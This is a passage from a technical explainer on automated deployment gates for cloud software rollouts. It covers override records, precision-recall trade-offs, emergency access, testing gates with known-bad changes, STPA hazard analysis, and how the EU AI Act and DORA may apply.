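Pauses can cause problems too. KL and colleagues note that each false alarm leaves more machines partly updated, and mixed versions can cause faults. The Azure Front Door outage of October 2025 began when customers' changes passed through two versions of the control plane.

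An approval should cover only the next stage of a rollout. Suppose a rollout must pass three checks, and the gate misses 20% of harmful changes at each one. If the misses are independent, 0.8% of harmful changes pass all three checks, but if the gate misses the same changes each time, 20% do. Repeated checks therefore help most with faults that become clearer as time passes or traffic grows.

Every check slows the rollout because it needs bake time. Cloudflare reduces the delay by updating its least critical groups of customers quickly and its most critical ones slowly. It also overlaps releases of its Workers service, so it could start more than 50 in one week.

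### Treat missing data as a reason to pause

One of Gandalf's two known misses in the control plane came from incomplete logs. A gate that lacks data from the changed machines should pause the deployment, then check whether the control group is still reporting. If only the changed machines have stopped reporting, the change is a likely cause and a rollback is reasonable. If both groups have stopped, the monitoring system has probably failed, and a rollback would not help. The gate should call an engineer if the data doesn't return within a set time.

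Under this rule, a monitoring failure could stop every rollout in the company, including the one that would fix it. The operator therefore needs an emergency way to deploy such fixes.

### Make overrides specific and temporary

A person who overrides a "no-go" should give their name and a reason, and the system should store both with the evidence available at the time. The most useful reason is a prediction that later data can contradict. When Azure's CRP team dismissed Gandalf's stop in the canary regions, it cited past experience. If the team had instead predicted that the failures would not recur when its update reached the pilot regions, the failures there would have shown at once that the reason was wrong.

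An override should apply to one verdict at one stage, and the gate should keep checking. That design gave the CRP team its second chance. The team that owned the failing component should also have had a say. Asking that team would have taken time, but its engineers were better placed to judge whether the failures were normal.

The records could also be used to check whether people override too often. Li and colleagues report that Gandalf's precision for data-plane rollouts was 92.4%, so about 8 of every 100 stops were wrong. If engineers had overridden 20 of those 100 stops, at least 12 of the overrides would have let a harmful change continue. Meta already records how engineers resolve alerts, so it could probably calculate this for each team.

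Such records take little effort to write, but writing them can become a formality, as Bainbridge warned about operators' logs. Managers can reduce this risk by regularly comparing a few of the stated reasons with what happened next.

An engineer who doubts a rollout should be able to stop it without justification, even after the gate has approved it, and investigate afterward. People in the labeling experiment corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort.

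### Show the evidence, including what the gate could not detect

Li and colleagues found that release managers are reluctant to trust an unexplained verdict on a critical task, even from an accurate system. With each decision, Gandalf ranks the faults and shows where they occurred, how their levels changed after the deployment, and how many nodes and customers they affected. Engineers can also see each fault's usual level, open the original error messages, and check whether the affected machines share a feature such as a hardware model.

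Most of this evidence helps to explain a stop. For an approval, a reviewer needs to know what the gate might have missed. A useful "go" notice might report that:

- the canary handled 23,500 requests, enough to detect a doubling of the error rate but not a smaller rise
- two of the 14 checks had no data
- engineers had told the gate to ignore restarts
- no server with a graphics processor had received the change yet

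A notice like this takes longer to read. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who saw more facts approved fewer harmful requests but took about twice as long to make each decision. The operator could show the full notice only for changes that could affect many customers.

### Choose precision or recall for each service

Engineers often summarize a gate's performance with the F1 score:

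F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Li and colleagues warn that scores of this type hide a choice that should vary between teams. The table compares two hypothetical gates with the same score, each facing 100 harmful changes.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmful changes missed | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate A | 95% | 80% | 0.87 | 20 | 4 |
| Gate B | 80% | 95% | 0.87 | 5 | 24 |

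Gate B prevents 15 more misses but causes 20 more false stops. It is the better choice if a miss does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as a false stop, which is true of most critical services. For the Meltdown and Spectre fixes, Azure chose very high recall, and its engineers also watched the rollout themselves on Gandalf's web pages. Cloudflare lets each team define its own measures of success, and some teams accept more false alarms so they can set stricter limits on errors.

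Meta's experience suggests that teams need help with this choice. Owners of health checks simply wanted to know whether a check was good. According to KL and colleagues, replaying past data worked because it showed the trade-off as the number of past incidents caught and false alarms raised. Documentation, a chat channel and regular office hours also fixed more poor checks than several quarters of work on dashboards.

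A team should not have complete freedom over its gate, because a false stop delays the team's own work, while a harmful change that gets through may damage another team's service. For services that many others depend on, the company could set a minimum recall that the owning team cannot lower.

### Keep a separate way to detect harm and undo it

Engineers need evidence of harm that does not come from the gate's own telemetry. Individual support tickets and test requests sent from outside the provider's network can provide it. In the Azure Front Door outage, ThousandEyes detected failures from outside the network four minutes after customers began having trouble. These signals are less useful for small faults.

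They also need a way to undo a change when the gate or the network has failed. During both of Cloudflare's outages in late 2025, security systems blocked engineers from tools they needed for the repair. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own products, so a network failure could also block access to the tools for fixing it. Some internal systems became unavailable during the outages, which slowed the engineers further.

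Cloudflare has since revised its "break glass" procedures, which give certain people extra permissions in an emergency. Previously, only a handful of people could use them, and they gave access to few tools. The company audited the tools engineers need to monitor, debug and change production systems. It then built backup ways to authorize access to 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies (servers that relay requests).

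After exercises with small teams, Cloudflare held a drill with more than 200 people on April 7, 2026. It also set up a communications team to work alongside engineers during major incidents, and this team practiced giving customers clearer and more regular updates.

The drill gave engineers practice with the new routes, but a drill can cover only the failures its planners think of. Facebook's drills before 2021 never included the loss of its backbone. Wider emergency access also gives attackers more routes to exploit and gives engineers another way around the gate. An operator can limit both risks by making the extra permissions expire, alerting a second team whenever someone uses them, and sending the repair through the normal gate afterward.

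### How to test for false passes

Replaying past incidents is the test that takes the fewest resources, and it harms nobody. Meta keeps 30 days of measurements at one-minute intervals for this purpose. Serious incidents are rare, so the last 30 days of data from one service may contain none. An operator could instead permanently keep the telemetry from every serious incident and replay it all whenever engineers change the gate. The results will still overstate how well the gate catches new problems, because engineers often add checks in response to those same incidents.

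Auditing approved changes can reveal kinds of harm that nobody expected, but it takes far more work. In the earlier example, a gate approved about 107,000 changes a year and missed about 110 of 2,190 harmful ones. If reviewers examined 3,000 randomly chosen approvals and found no harm, they could be 95% confident that no more than about 0.1% of approvals were harmful, which corresponds to a recall of at least 95%. At half an hour per change, the audit would take 1,500 hours, or most of one person's working year.

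Reviewers could concentrate on suspicious approvals, but this leaves the number of harmful changes among the rest uncertain. Suppose engineers made an urgent fix soon after 2,000 of the approved changes. If reviewers examine 500 of these and find 20 harmful ones, the 2,000 probably include about 80. If they also examine 500 of the other 105,000 approvals and find no harmful changes, those 105,000 could still include about 630.

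The third method is to send known-bad changes through the gate in a safe environment, such as an isolated copy of the service with simulated traffic. Engineers can recreate past incidents with altered details, and should include the faults that gates tend to miss, such as slow memory leaks, crashes after the health check, incomplete logs, and harm that appears only on one type of hardware or in another service. The results may not carry over fully to production.

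If people also approve changes, they should sometimes receive changes known to be harmful, without being told. This would measure how many they miss and give them practice, since they would otherwise see very few harmful changes.

### The rule of three

A gate that catches every known-bad change may still miss others. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches all of n independent test changes is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

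m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3 ÷ n

The same formula gave the limit for Rogers' successful upgrades. The approximation, called the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The last column of the table shows each limit applied to the 2,190 harmful changes in the example.

| Tests without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | False passes a year at that rate |
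|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 567 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 107 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 22 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 |

If the gate misses one change, the operator needs about 93 tests in total, instead of 60, to keep the limit at 5%. Engineers will naturally repair the gate after a miss, and they then need new tests. Repeating the same 60 would give little evidence about other faults, because the engineers have just adjusted the gate to pass those tests.

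The limit applies only to faults like those in the tests, because the formula treats the tests as a random sample of all harmful changes, and engineers can build only the faults they think of. Suppose 80% of real harmful changes cause quick crashes and 20% cause slow leaks, and the gate catches every crash but no leaks. If all 60 tests are crashes, the gate catches all 60 and its miss rate appears to be below 5%, when it is actually 20%.

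Covering more types of fault helps, but each type needs enough tests. With 12 tests for each of five types and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate for any one type is 22%. Bringing that limit below 5% for every type takes 60 tests of each, or 300 in all, again with no misses. The tests must also be independent, because 60 versions of the same defect provide little more evidence than one.

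### Looking for unsafe actions before they happen

Engineers can also use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to search for dangers that have never caused an incident. STPA is part of STAMP, a safety framework that Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Google engineers explain how they use STPA.

STAMP treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. A controller acts on a process and receives feedback about the process's state. Analysts list each of the controller's actions and consider four ways it could be unsafe. The table applies these to a deployment gate.

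| Unsafe action | Example for a gate |
|---|---|
| The controller does not take a necessary action | The gate lets a harmful configuration continue, as in the Azure Front Door outage |
| It takes a wrong or inadequate action | It stops a harmless operating-system update and lets the harmful agent update continue |
| It acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order | It pauses the rollout after the change has reached every region |
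| It stops an action too soon or continues it too long | It ends the pause while customers are still having problems |

The analysts then look for possible causes in the controller's behavior, its feedback, the delivery of its action, and the behavior of the process it controls. Google's canary failure in 2016 was a delivery fault, because the correct verdict never reached the program that distributed the configuration.

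Google's published example is an automatic tool that adjusts quotas, the limits on how much computing capacity an internal service may use. If a service consistently uses less than its quota, the tool reduces the quota. Engineers had worked hard on the tool's algorithm but understood less about its feedback, a complicated calculation of the service's current use. If the result was too low, the tool would work exactly as designed and cut the quota below what the service needed.

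In 2021, a quota tool received incorrect figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below actual use. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but it never notified anyone. The reduction then took effect and caused a significant outage. A bake time or pause in a gate can have the same weakness, because people can correct a mistake only if they know about it.

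Google's training slides on STPA, also hosted by USENIX (2025), use a rollback as an example. The engineer is the controller, and the feedback is response errors, the rollout timeline and customer complaints. If the telemetry omits the errors, the complaints are the only remaining evidence of harm, which is a good reason to keep them separate from the gate.

Google reports that these analyses have found hundreds of dangerous scenarios and that each analysis took weeks of engineers' time. Klein, Barroso and Holthaus report in *STPA for Software Workshop* that Barroso has applied STPA and a related method to dozens of critical systems at Google. The USENIX article does not compare the results with those of an ordinary design review, so it is unclear how many of these scenarios Google would have found anyway. The 2021 example is also easier to follow in hindsight than it would have been to predict.

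### Does the EU AI Act require human oversight of a gate?

The European Union's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, involving a person does not exempt a system from the high-risk category.

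The Act applies to a gate only if the gate is an AI system. One of the Act's recitals (introductory explanations) excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act therefore probably doesn't cover Meta's checks, which use thresholds set by engineers, but it probably does cover Gandalf's trained classifier.

An AI system can be high-risk if it is a "safety component" in the operation of critical digital infrastructure. The recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* defines this infrastructure using a list in Directive 2022/2557 that includes cloud and datacenter services. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says that, under the draft guidelines, the organization using the system must also be a designated "critical entity" under that directive, so the same gate could be high-risk at one company and not at another.

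The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component, effective July 27, 2026. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used only for non-safety purposes, such as optimizing performance, service efficiency or automation, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Parliament and Council explain that the old definition risked classifying too many systems as high-risk, and that the provider determines a system's intended purpose.

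The European Commission's page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, classifies an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing center as high-risk. It excludes systems that manage trouble tickets, optimize a network or predict its load. It also excludes a system that warns power-grid operators of a coming outage, partly because that system does not act by itself. A gate that stops rollouts acts by itself, so this reason would not exempt it.

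Even so, an ordinary deployment gate is probably not high-risk. The draft guidelines require a safety component to protect the infrastructure's physical integrity directly, whereas a gate mainly protects the availability of a service. The main counterargument is that a gate's failure could endanger people by causing an outage. The Rogers outage left many people in Canada unable to call emergency services, so a gate for a similar network might qualify. A gate for updates to a datacenter's fire-alarm software might also qualify, since the guidelines cover systems that supervise another safety system.

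This assessment could change. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on May 19, before Parliament and the Council adopted the new definition. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reports that the final version is due by the end of 2026. The guidelines are not binding.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties. For critical infrastructure, they apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, they apply from August 2, 2028. Systems already in use on those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A gate like Gandalf could therefore remain exempt for years even if it were high-risk. It is unclear whether retraining its classifier would count as a significant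 change.

Companies that provide or use an AI system, whatever its risk, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, taking into account the staff's training and how they use the system. The amended Act does not require companies to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### Financial-sector rules

Cloud providers also face rules through their financial customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to test, approve and record changes to their own IT systems, whether or not AI is involved. A bank cannot do this for the host operating system of a public cloud, so it has to rely on its contract with the provider. That contract must cover matters such as help during incidents and, for important functions, the right to audit the provider.

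DORA also places the most important technology suppliers under direct European oversight. In November 2025, the EU's financial supervisors designated AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft among them. The supervisors can request information, carry out inspections and make recommendations, including on how a provider rolls out patches and updates. They could ask for a provider's override records and the results of its tests with known-bad changes, but they do not approve individual rollouts.
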